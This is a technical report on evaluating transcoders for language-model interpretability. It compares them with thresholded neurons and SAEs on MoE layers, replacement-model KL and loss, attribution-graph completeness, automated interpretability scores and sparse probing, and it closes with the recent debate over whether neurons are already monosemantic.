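Shabalin and Piotrowski's main objection to transcoders for MoE models is that they have too few features per neuron. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base has 256 routed experts and one shared expert with 512 neurons each, or 131,584 neurons in total. A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features, almost exactly two per neuron. They count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, so a transcoder that learned the layer perfectly could contain just a copy of each unit. There would be little point in training it, because the neurons are already available. A transcoder of the same width for Gemma 3 4B has about 26 features per neuron.

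They tested this by training transcoders with 32 active features on the whole block in layer 26, with the usual random starting values and with encoders that start at the neurons:

| Starting values | Features that match a neuron | Neurons matched by at least one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.8% | 25.6% |
| Neuron directions | 30.7% | 44.0% |

Neither transcoder came close to a full copy. With random starting values, neurons that fired often were more likely to have a matching feature. Even without a sparsity limit, only 72.6 per cent of the original neurons had a match in the full-size dense copy of a Gemma 3 4B MLP sublayer described earlier.

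They recommend against using transcoders with an expansion factor below 4, which they say rules out transcoders for MoE models in practice. If the factor is counted relative to the neurons, the transcoders' size explains why. A transcoder feature has two vectors and a gated neuron has three, so a transcoder with four features per neuron has 8/3, or about 2.7, times as many parameters as the block it approximates. Experts account for most of an MoE model's weights, so transcoders for all layers would be more than twice as large as the model. Matching the 26 features per neuron of the Gemma transcoder would take about 3.4 million features in each layer.

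The neurons of an MoE layer are also a better starting point than those of a dense layer. With eight routed experts and the shared one active, only 4,608 of the 131,584 neurons, about 3.5 per cent, can be nonzero on a given token, so the layer is already wide and sparsely active before any neurons are removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found signs that MoE neurons are more specific too. In the two-word phrase test described earlier, the best neuron for a phrase fired most strongly on text containing it in 20.1 per cent of cases in the MoE model Gemma 4 26B A4B, and in almost none in a dense model.

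The evidence against MoE transcoders is still limited to one layer of one model at a single sparsity level. Shabalin and Piotrowski's other observations suggest that learned features within experts could be useful. They built circuit graphs from the neurons of Gemma 4 26B A4B for 23 short prompts and added up the influence of each expert's neurons. They used the Gini index to measure how unevenly influence was distributed among experts. The index is 0 if all experts have equal influence and close to 1 if one expert has almost all of it. It averaged 0.92 within a layer, whereas it would have been 0.62 if the eight experts active at each token had shared the influence equally. The two most influential routed experts in a layer accounted for more than half of the routed experts' total influence.

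In a few hand-inspected graphs of two Qwen models, the neurons of the dominant expert tended to share a theme. This suggests that a model may represent a concept as a combination of a few neurons within one expert, a kind of structure that a transcoder could separate.

The shared expert may be the best place to try this. In Gemma 4 26B A4B it carried at least half of the influence in most layers, and in the Qwen graphs its neurons were important but largely polysemantic. It also processes every token, so training data is not scarce. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a transcoder for the shared expert alone would need only about 13,000 features to have 26 for each of the expert's 512 neurons.

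## Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP

Reconstruction scores treat all errors of the same size alike, but the later layers of a model may ignore one error and react strongly to another. To find out how much the errors matter, researchers put the transcoder into the language model and see how the predictions change. For one layer, the procedure uses the same kind of hook that captured the activations:

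1. The program runs the original model on held-out text and stores its next-token probabilities at every position.
2. It runs the model on the same text again. This time a hook feeds the MLP sublayer's input to the transcoder and returns the transcoder's output in place of the sublayer's own.
3. The later layers run as usual on the altered residual stream.
4. The program compares the two sets of probabilities.

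The transcoder's output must enter the model at the point where its training target was taken. A model with one or more components swapped in this way is called a replacement model.

### Comparing two sets of predictions

Three measures are common. The first is the rise in cross-entropy loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The second is the KL divergence from the original model's probabilities P to the replacement model's probabilities Q:

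KL = Σ_v P(v) log (P(v) / Q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and researchers average the result over positions. The third, top-token agreement, is the share of positions where both models rank the same token first.

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show how the measures differ. The table gives the token probabilities at one position for the original model and three possible replacement models.

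| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | KL | Same top token | Change in loss if token 2 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.023 | Yes | −0.29 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.058 | No | −0.43 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.364 | Yes | +1.79 |

Top-token agreement ranks C above B, although C's probabilities are much further from the original. The loss can also mislead at a single position. A and B both have a lower loss than the original if token 2 comes next, and decreases like these cancel out some of the increases at other positions. KL is never negative, so it has no such cancellation.

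If the text followed the original model's probabilities exactly, the average rise in loss would equal the KL. For A, token 1 would come next 60 per cent of the time and raise the loss by 0.182, while token 2 would come next 30 per cent of the time and lower it by 0.288, for an average rise of 0.023. Real text doesn't follow the model's probabilities, so the two numbers differ in practice. KL is the better measure of imitation, because a replacement model that predicted text better than the original would still be a poor copy of it.

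### The baseline behind "loss recovered"

A rise of 0.05 in the loss is hard to judge without knowing how much the MLP sublayer contributes. Researchers therefore often compare it with the damage from removing (ablating) the sublayer altogether:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_replacement) / (L_ablated − L_original)

A score of 100 per cent means that the replacement does as well as the original, and 0 means that it does no better than having no sublayer. But there are several ways to remove a sublayer. Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average output over a dataset. Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.00 and the replacement model has a loss of 3.05:

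| Baseline | Loss after ablation | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 3.20 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 75% |
| Zero ablation | 4.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 95% |

The transcoder and its errors are the same in both rows. Zero ablation raises the loss more than mean ablation because it also removes the constant part of the output, which the later layers rely on. With the losses above, a transcoder that used no features and always output the mean would recover 80 per cent of the loss against zero ablation and none against mean ablation.

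The same issue arises in circuit analysis. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a part of a circuit whose output is constant and non-zero on the task. Zero-ablating that part is likely to give a very bad score, while replacing its output with its output on another input gives a very good score, because the two outputs are the same.

Mean ablation is the stricter baseline here, but it has a weakness too. If mean ablation raised the loss only to 3.06, the same transcoder would recover just 17 per cent, even though the model's predictions had barely worsened. Researchers can avoid both problems by publishing the three losses instead of the percentage alone.

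### Transcoders and SAEs in three models

Dunefsky and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind, on GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. For each model, they trained transcoders and SAEs with several sparsity penalties, inserted each one into the model, and measured the loss on the same 3.2 million tokens of OpenWebText. They plotted the loss against L0, with the losses of the original and mean-ablated models as the best and worst cases.

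At equal sparsity, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger ones. The transcoders also had the harder task, because they had to compute the MLP sublayer's output from its input. The SAEs were trained on the output itself, so in this test the real sublayer still ran and the SAEs only had to reproduce its result.

The main caveat is that Dunefsky and colleagues chose the learning rate by testing several values on transcoders, then used it for the SAEs too because they lacked the computing power for a second search. They did tune the sparsity penalty separately for each, but they acknowledge that better settings might have made the SAEs more faithful than the transcoders. The experiment is therefore good evidence that imitating the MLP is at least nearly as faithful as reconstructing its output, and weaker evidence that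 transcoders are better. They list as a limitation that transcoders are about as unfaithful as SAEs by this measure.

### Replacing every layer at once

Explaining a whole prediction requires transcoders in every layer, and their errors interact. When only layer 5 has a transcoder, that transcoder receives the kind of input it was trained on. When layers 1 to 4 have transcoders too, its input contains their errors. Its output is then wrong both because its input is wrong and because it approximates the MLP imperfectly even on correct input. The attention sublayers also compute their patterns from the altered residual stream, so heads may attend to different tokens.

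In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP sublayer of a small 18-layer Anthropic model with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and left attention running as usual. Their largest CLT had 10 million features in total, an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. With this CLT, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50 per cent of cases. Agreement improved with the number of features, and CLTs did better than transcoders trained separately for each layer.

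Replacing all the MLPs can change half the predictions even if each replacement is accurate. The model has 17 MLP sublayers. If each replacement alone changed the top token in 4 per cent of cases, and these changes were independent and permanent, about 50 per cent of predictions (0.96¹⁷) would stay the same. Real errors are neither independent nor permanent, so this rough calculation can't be used to estimate how accurate each replacement was.

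The choice of text also made the test hard. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, to leave out trivial ones. When the model is unsure, a small error can easily change its top token, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

### An exact match on a single prompt

A replacement model that gets half the tokens wrong is a poor basis for explaining a particular prediction. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which they correct for one prompt:

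1. They run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and the output of every MLP sublayer.
2. They run the transcoders on the original model's activations and record the error, ε = MLP(x) − TC(x), at every layer and token.
3. They put the transcoders in place of the MLP sublayers, add the recorded errors as constants, and hold the attention patterns and denominators at their stored values.

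Since TC(x) + ε = MLP(x), every activation and logit now equals the original model's. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' activation functions, so each feature's pre-activation is exactly the sum of the contributions to it.

The small transcoder from the start of this report has a recorded error of (−0.1, −0.2) on the input (2, 1). On the input (4, 2), it outputs (0.5, 9). Adding the recorded error gives (0.4, 8.8), which will usually differ from the MLP's output. Hanna and Ameisen note that the local model behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because the error terms were recorded on that input.

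The exact match is not evidence that the transcoders are good, because it holds for every transcoder. If a transcoder always output zero, the error term would be the whole MLP output, (0.4, 2.8), and the logits would still match exactly, even though the graph would explain nothing.

Something close to this happens on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled capitals and misspelled words, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The local replacement model's output also matched the original's on this prompt.

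The match also does not show that the transcoders and the MLP sublayers reach the same output in the same way. Testing that requires changing the activations and comparing how the original model and the model with transcoders respond.

### How much of the explanation runs through errors

Because the output always matches, the useful measurement is how much of it depends on the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the possible output tokens. Each edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another. To calculate scores, they take the absolute value of each contribution and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1.

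The strength of a path is the product of the edges along it. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The row of B for an output token gives every node's influence on that token. Two scores follow from this, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) sums up as measures of how thoroughly the features explain the computation:

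- **Completeness** is the share of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings instead of errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.
- **Replacement score** is the share of complete paths that lead from the embeddings to the output through features alone. The remaining paths start at an error.

For example, a graph might have one output token and one feature. The output gets 0.7 of its input from the feature, 0.2 directly from an embedding and 0.1 from an error. The feature gets 0.6 of its input from an embedding and 0.4 from another error.

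| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.62 |
| Completeness | (1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.7) | 0.78 |

Completeness counts each well-explained step, even if the path behind it eventually leads to an error. The replacement score falls as paths get longer, because it counts only paths with no errors.

Ameisen and colleagues publish two graphs for the same prompt, a sentence that ends with "available via" and continues with "telephone". The graph from the 10-million-feature CLT has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness is similar, at 0.78, but the replacement score is only 0.37. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the separate transcoders. If paths on the first prompt had the same lengths and every step lost the same share to errors,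 the replacement scores would be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the published figures. The CLT's advantage on the first prompt therefore seems to come mainly from shorter paths.

Published scores also depend on pruning. A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by their default setting. Draye and colleagues report a completeness of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and the replacement score of about 0.8 mentioned earlier. These figures aren't comparable with those for the telephone prompt, because the models and prompts differ.

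Both scores are less demanding than full replacement. They use activations from the original model, so one layer's error never affects the next layer's features. They also keep the original attention patterns, which a fully replaced model has to recompute.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Researchers can judge whether a transcoder is worth training by comparing it with thresholded neurons, a sparse baseline that needs no new features. This baseline runs the original MLP sublayer, keeps the k neurons with the largest absolute activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. For example, if four neurons have activations of 3, −2, 0.5 and 0.1 and k = 2, the first two remain. Here too, Shabalin and Piotrowski treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, because a gated neuron can respond to different things with each sign.

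Dunefsky and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind on a single task. They prompted GPT2-small with "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", varying the last two digits of the first year from 00 to 99, and measured how strongly the model preferred later years to earlier ones. In one late layer, they kept only the k features or k neurons whose activations varied most across the prompts.

With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons did. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, apparently because it raised the scores of all years about equally. Removing that feature fixed the drop, but the researchers chose to remove it after seeing the result. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, but even the full transcoder didn't recover all of it.

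Ameisen and colleagues tested the baseline on general text. They set every neuron below a threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on reconstruction, replacement and interpretability.

The neuron selection method may have disadvantaged the baseline. A single threshold for all layers would keep too few neurons where activations are small and too many where they are large. The tenfold growth of activations in Qwen 3 would cause this problem, and Ameisen and colleagues saw the residual stream grow in their 18-layer model too. Keeping a fixed number of neurons per layer avoids it.

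Removing the weak neurons also changes the output in predictable ways, such as making it too short. Shabalin and Piotrowski correct for this with one trained matrix and one bias vector per layer:

ŷ = W_recon y_k + b

Here y_k is the output of the MLP sublayer when only its top k neurons are kept. Suppose y_k is (0.3, 2.0) and the full output is (0.4, 2.8). A matrix that multiplies y_k by 1.4 gives (0.42, 2.8), which reduces the squared error from 0.65 to 0.0004. In practice, the same matrix is applied to every token, so the improvement is smaller.

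The correction doesn't change which neurons are active or what they respond to. It can be merged into W_down, which gives each neuron a new write vector. The correction matrix is also much smaller than a transcoder. For Gemma 3 4B, it has about 6.6 million entries per layer, while a transcoder with 262,144 features has about 1.3 billion weights.

### Lower KL with a higher error

Without the correction, Shabalin and Piotrowski's results on Gemma 3 4B matched those of Ameisen and colleagues, with neurons worse than transcoders on both FVU and KL. With the correction, the neurons had lower KL than the transcoders but still had higher FVU. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in the other models they tested.

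The two measures can disagree because the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Suppose the MLP output has two dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and an error in the first changes the logits ten times as much as an equal error in the second. Squaring makes that a factor of 100:

| | Squared error, dimension 1 | Squared error, dimension 2 | FVU | Squared effect on the logits |
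|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% | 100 × 0.10 + 0.10 = 10.1 |
| Method 2 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 45.5% | 100 × 0.01 + 0.90 = 1.9 |

Method 2 fails to explain nearly half the variance but changes the predictions less, because it is accurate on the parts of the MLP output that most affect them. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so method 2 would have the lower KL divergence.

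Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried adding more terms to the correction, including a skip connection from the layer's input and an extra trained contribution for each active neuron. These lowered the FVU but not the KL. With the skip connection, the neurons also had a lower FVU than the transcoders, so the two measures disagree only for the plain linear correction. However, skip transcoders would be a fairer comparison for the version with a skip connection.

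Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude from these results that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. If so, a lower FVU is a poor reason to prefer one replacement model to another.

Results on the replacement score are more mixed. On 30 prompts, in the practical range of 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than graphs built from neurons, but graphs built from TopK transcoders did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski group this score with FVU as a measure of reconstruction because it depends on the size of the error terms, not on the predictions of a fully replaced model.

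### When training includes the test

One objection to the KL result is that the transcoders and the neurons' correction were trained differently. The transcoders were trained only to reproduce MLP outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction on a combination of FVU and KL, so it could learn which errors matter to the predictions. They also trained it on up to 164 million tokens of FineWeb, the collection from which the test text came. The transcoders had no such adjustment to the text.

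This weakens the claim that neurons contain more of what the model uses. The corrected neurons might do better because of the neurons themselves, the training on KL, or both. It matters less for the claim that FVU and KL can diverge, because all versions of the correction were trained on the same two losses, and the ones with extra terms still reduced only the FVU.

A fair test would give the transcoders the same treatment as the corrected neurons. End-to-end training trains an SAE on its effect on the model's predictions throughout, which takes a lot of compute because each step has to run the rest of the language model. *Revisiting End-to-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) argues that a brief period of such training at the end is enough. Shabalin and Piotrowski use this paper's method of scaling the KL loss to match the FVU loss, but they compare their corrected neurons with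 transcoders that had no fine-tuning. If Karvonen's conclusion also holds for transcoders, the same short fine-tune should lower their KL, and the neurons' lead could shrink or disappear.

Training on predictions alone would create a different problem, because transcoders could learn to cancel each other's errors instead of matching their MLP sublayers. Suppose the transcoder in layer 4 adds an error of (1, 0) to the residual stream and the one in layer 5 learns to add (−1, 0) to its own output. If nothing in between reads the error, the predictions are perfect, but neither transcoder matches its MLP sublayer. Ameisen and colleagues hope that requiring a match at every layer, and not only at the final output, makes the replacement model less likely to reach the same output through a different computation. Keeping the reconstruction loss while fine-tuning on KL serves the same purpose.

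Training on the graph scores has also proved difficult. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly but got unstable, noisy results, so they train on reconstruction error instead.

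## Testing whether the features are interpretable

A transcoder that imitates its MLP sublayer well still explains little if people cannot tell what its features mean. Researchers test this in several ways, which measure different things. They check whether the texts that activate a feature share a pattern that a reader can see, whether a written description of that pattern predicts whether the feature will activate on new text, and whether a concept they care about has a feature of its own.

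A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a feature's strongest activations all fall on the word "plaintiff", but it also fires weakly on recipes and song lyrics. Its strongest examples share a clear pattern, but the description "legal terms" would miss many of its activations. And a researcher looking for a "defendant" feature might find none, even if the "plaintiff" feature is clear.

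### Blind rating by a person

The simplest test is to read the examples. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same sublayer's input. They rated them as follows:

1. For each feature, they found the passages in a sample of OpenWebText that activated it most strongly.
2. They shuffled the 100 features together and displayed each one's passages without showing which network it came from.
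3. They recorded whether the passages seemed to share an interpretable pattern.
4. They looked up the origin of the features only after rating all of them.

They used an SAE on the MLP input, so both encoders take the same vectors as input. They chose the MLP input rather than the output because the rating depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
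|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but apparently tied to a single token | 6 | 16 |

The last row is a subset of the first. With 50 features from each network, the difference between 41 and 38 is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16, so the main count doesn't show a clear difference between the two networks. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude only that the features are about equally interpretable.

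The transcoder and the SAE differ more clearly in their single-token features, which fire on one word regardless of context. Such features are easy to interpret but add little to what the text already shows. Without them, the transcoder has 35 interpretable features and the SAE has 22, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Dunefsky and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, which rests on one layer of one model.

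Blinding stops a rater from favouring one method, but not from seeing patterns that aren't there. Adding random directions to the shuffled set would show how often that happens. Reading only the strongest examples can also mislead the rater. If a feature fires on 10,000 tokens and the rater sees the top 20, they can't tell whether the other 99.8 per cent fit the same pattern. The choice of text matters too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

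### Scoring a written description

Automated tests can cover more features and weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B both to write descriptions and to test them. They collected each feature's activations over 10 million tokens and divided them by strength into ten groups of equal size. The model saw four examples from each group, with the active tokens highlighted, and wrote a description. It then used the description in three tests:

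- **Detection.** The model gets 50 new passages that activate the feature, five from each strength group, and 50 that don't. It has to tell them apart using the description.
- **Fuzzing.** Some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the model judges whether they are the ones on which the feature fires.
- **Simulation.** The model predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.

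The table shows scores averaged over 500 features per network. Guessing would give about 50 per cent on detection and fuzzing. A dash marks a network that Paulo and colleagues didn't test.

| Model | Active features | Detection: SAE | Detection: transcoder | Detection: skip | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
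| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7 | – | 83.8 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7 | – | 79.4 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8 | – | 79.6 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 |

Simulation, which takes more computation, covered only 50 features per network and gave the same ranking, with the SAEs scoring 0.28 to 0.35 and the skip transcoders 0.42 to 0.51. Paulo and colleagues used simulation to test a plain transcoder only in Pythia-160M, where it scored 0.46.

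Two differences between the studies could explain why the transcoders' lead is much larger here than in the blind rating. Paulo and colleagues trained their SAEs on the MLP's output, so the SAE and transcoder encoders took different vectors as input. They also tested weak activations, where the SAE descriptions lost accuracy faster than the transcoder descriptions. A rater who saw only the strongest examples would have missed that difference. Repeating the automated test with SAEs trained on the MLP's input would separate the two explanations.

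A description can get a high detection score even if it is far too broad. Suppose a feature fires only on "plaintiff" and the description is "legal text". If the non-activating passages are chosen at random, few will be about law, so the description will seem accurate. The test also uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in use. For example, a description might correctly flag 90 per cent of activating passages and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest, for a detection score of 92.5. If only one passage in 1,000 activates the feature, 100,000 passages will produce 90 correct flags and 4,995 false ones.

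A low score can result from either an uninterpretable feature or a poor description of it. A feature with a subtle but consistent meaning will score badly if the language model can't describe the pattern.

### Sorting examples without a description

Sort evaluations avoid this problem by leaving out the description. Shabalin and Piotrowski follow a procedure from Anthropic. They give a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten excerpts that activate feature A and ten that activate feature B. The model then assigns one more excerpt to one of the two features. Each excerpt is up to 40 tokens long, and guessing would be right half the time.

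They compared transcoder features from Gemma Scope 2 with single neurons at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using 500 trials for each setting. As in their replacement test, they kept only the most active neurons and split them by sign. They selected the excerpts in two ways:

- **Top sampling** uses the ten excerpts with the strongest activations. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features.
- **Quantile sampling** sorts all of a unit's excerpts by strength, divides them into ten equal groups and draws one from each. The neurons' scores fell noticeably compared with those of the transcoder features, especially when the researchers kept more neurons per token and so included weaker activations.

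These results give some support to both the older view that neurons are polysemantic and the newer view that they are clean. For example, the strongest excerpts for one neuron in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B contain "apologies", "apology" and "apologize", and the neuron raises the probability of the same words in the output. Someone who read only those excerpts would call it an apology neuron. The quantile result means that such labels cover less of what a typical neuron responds to than they do for a typical transcoder feature.

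Even with quantile sampling, a unit can pass a sort evaluation without having a single meaning. Suppose unit A fires equally often on legal text and on Hebrew, and unit B fires on recipes. If the extra excerpt is legal text, the judging model needs only one legal example among A's ten, and the chance of at least one is 99.9 per cent. A unit with two unrelated meanings therefore scores almost as well as a unit with one. If A had 20 equally common meanings, the chance of a matching example would fall to about 40 per cent, and the score would drop. The test is therefore much better at detecting units with many meanings than units with two or three. This matters especially for neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's wider activations form several coherent clusters.

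### Looking for a particular concept

Sparse probing starts from a concept and looks for a unit that detects it, whereas the tests so far interpret a given feature. The researcher takes texts with and without the concept, finds the unit whose average activation differs most between the two groups, and trains a simple classifier on that unit alone. The usual metric is the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

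Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 classification tasks from earlier work on SAEs, covering subjects such as sentiment, programming code and toxic language. The table shows four of their nine comparisons. A win means a lead of more than 0.005 with a single unit.

| Model | One neuron | One transcoder feature | 16 neurons | 16 features | Tasks won by neurons | Tasks won by the transcoder | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
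| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 70 | 18 | 25 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 | 0.819 | 0.909 | 0.890 | 79 | 15 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.925 | 0.910 | 80 | 15 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.817 | 0.906 | 0.887 | 83 | 6 | 24 |

Neurons scored higher on average in all nine comparisons. The researchers chose the best layer for each task by its score on the test data, which inflates the scores of both methods.

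These AUC scores do not show that neurons represent the concepts as well as transcoder features do, because a unit can have a high AUC by varying with a concept without being specific to it. Suppose a transcoder feature fires on 60 per cent of the toxic texts and on none of the others. It gives the remaining 40 per cent of toxic texts the same score as the harmless ones, so its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. A neuron that is active on every text, but runs about 1.2 standard deviations higher on toxic ones, also has an AUC of about 0.8, even though the fact that it is active does not indicate that a text is toxic.

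Paulo and colleagues found that skip transcoders and SAEs also do about equally well on sparse probing, though skip transcoders do slightly better in later layers.

### Why a good probe need not mean a dedicated feature

The tasks on which transcoders beat neurons consistently involved detecting two-word phrases, or bigrams. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built the larger test of 1,500 phrases mentioned earlier. For each phrase, such as "social security", they collected 1,600 texts that end with it and 1,600 near misses. Half of the near misses have only the second word, as in "national security", and half only the first, as in "social media".

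In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single transcoder feature had an average AUC of 0.96 to 0.99, depending on the layer, and the best single neuron had 0.85 to 0.89. With eight units each, the neurons also reached 0.98 to 0.99, which nearly closed the gap. Judging by these scores alone, a few neurons seem to detect phrases nearly as well as the transcoder does.

The researchers then looked at the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. This text contained the target phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases for the transcoder and 0.0 per cent for the neurons.

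An invented neuron shows how this can happen:

| Text ends with | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|
| "social security" | 1.2 |
| "national security" | 0.9 |
| "social media" | 0.1 |
| "retirement pension" (not in the probe's data) | 8.0 |

A threshold at 1 separates the phrase from both kinds of near miss, so the probe has a perfect AUC. The neuron mainly responds to text about pensions and responds weakly to a related phrase, but the probe's data contains no such text, so the probe can't show this. With eight neurons, the classifier can also combine weak signals from several neurons, none of which detects the phrase on its own.

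Looking at the strongest example corrects for this, but it still judges a feature only by the top of its activation range. A feature could have the right phrase in its strongest example and fire mostly on other text. A feature that responds to both "social security" and "Medicare" could also count as a failure because its strongest example contains "Medicare". The result also depends heavily on training, as the earlier comparison of Matryoshka and plain transcoders on Qwen 3 4B showed. Neurons in that model matched 0.6 per cent of the phrases. These results show at most that some transcoders have dedicated features for many common phrases, and that these dense models almost never have dedicated neurons for them.

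When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 become active, none of them specific to that colour. Transcoder features at the same layer combine two to four neurons each, and some respond only to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate meanings that are mixed together in individual neurons.

### Identifying a feature without seeing any text

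All these tests measure when a unit fires, not why. A reader who has seen the activating examples may also accept any circuit that fits the pattern and dismiss any that doesn't. Dunefsky and colleagues designed their blind case studies to prevent this. The researcher is not allowed to see the tokens of any prompt and can refer to them only by position. The researcher can compute activations and contributions on the hidden prompts and use anything that depends only on the weights. This includes the de-embeddings described earlier, which show how much each vocabulary token would directly raise a feature's activation.

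In the case described earlier, the researchers started out knowing only that a GPT2-small feature fired at strength 11.91 on token 37 of a hidden prompt. They traced it back to features for an opening parenthesis at token 31, a surname at token 35, a year at token 36 and a semicolon at token 37, and guessed that it fires on semicolons in academic citations. They identified the surname feature, which is in the seventh layer, only through its connections to first-layer features.

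A second hidden prompt gave a similar pattern, along with a feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Retrieved" and "Springer". The researchers looked at the text only after this, and found that the first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

The success supports two claims that activating examples can't test: that the connections computed from the weights reflect what makes the feature fire on real text, and that the intermediate features are interpretable enough to serve as steps in an argument. If the surname feature had been a meaningless mixture, the argument would have failed at token 35.

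Even under these rules, knowing which first-layer features are active on a prompt is close to reading it, because those features often correspond to a single token. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore ran most of their case studies under a stricter rule that forbade using the first layer's activations on the prompt. The final check also used only the examples that activated the feature most strongly, so a guess that fit them could still be wrong about weaker ones.

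### The renewed case for neurons

If single neurons were interpretable enough, there would be less reason to train a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing computation as SAE features. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

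Much of the argument is that earlier researchers gave up on neurons too soon. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took this as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects V shapes. If so, it should respond to other V-shaped things, which the "cat and car" reading doesn't predict. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron does respond to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. In a language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded characters and on some Bengali text. When decoded, the strings contained words with "pr".

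The contrast with earlier figures is large but hard to interpret. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The newsletter thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Even here, the tools and the standard for "one main meaning" have changed. Cammarata says that the share depends on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what counts as one thing.

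Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper on the blind case studies, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that even if researchers can understand part of what a neuron does, they will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it.

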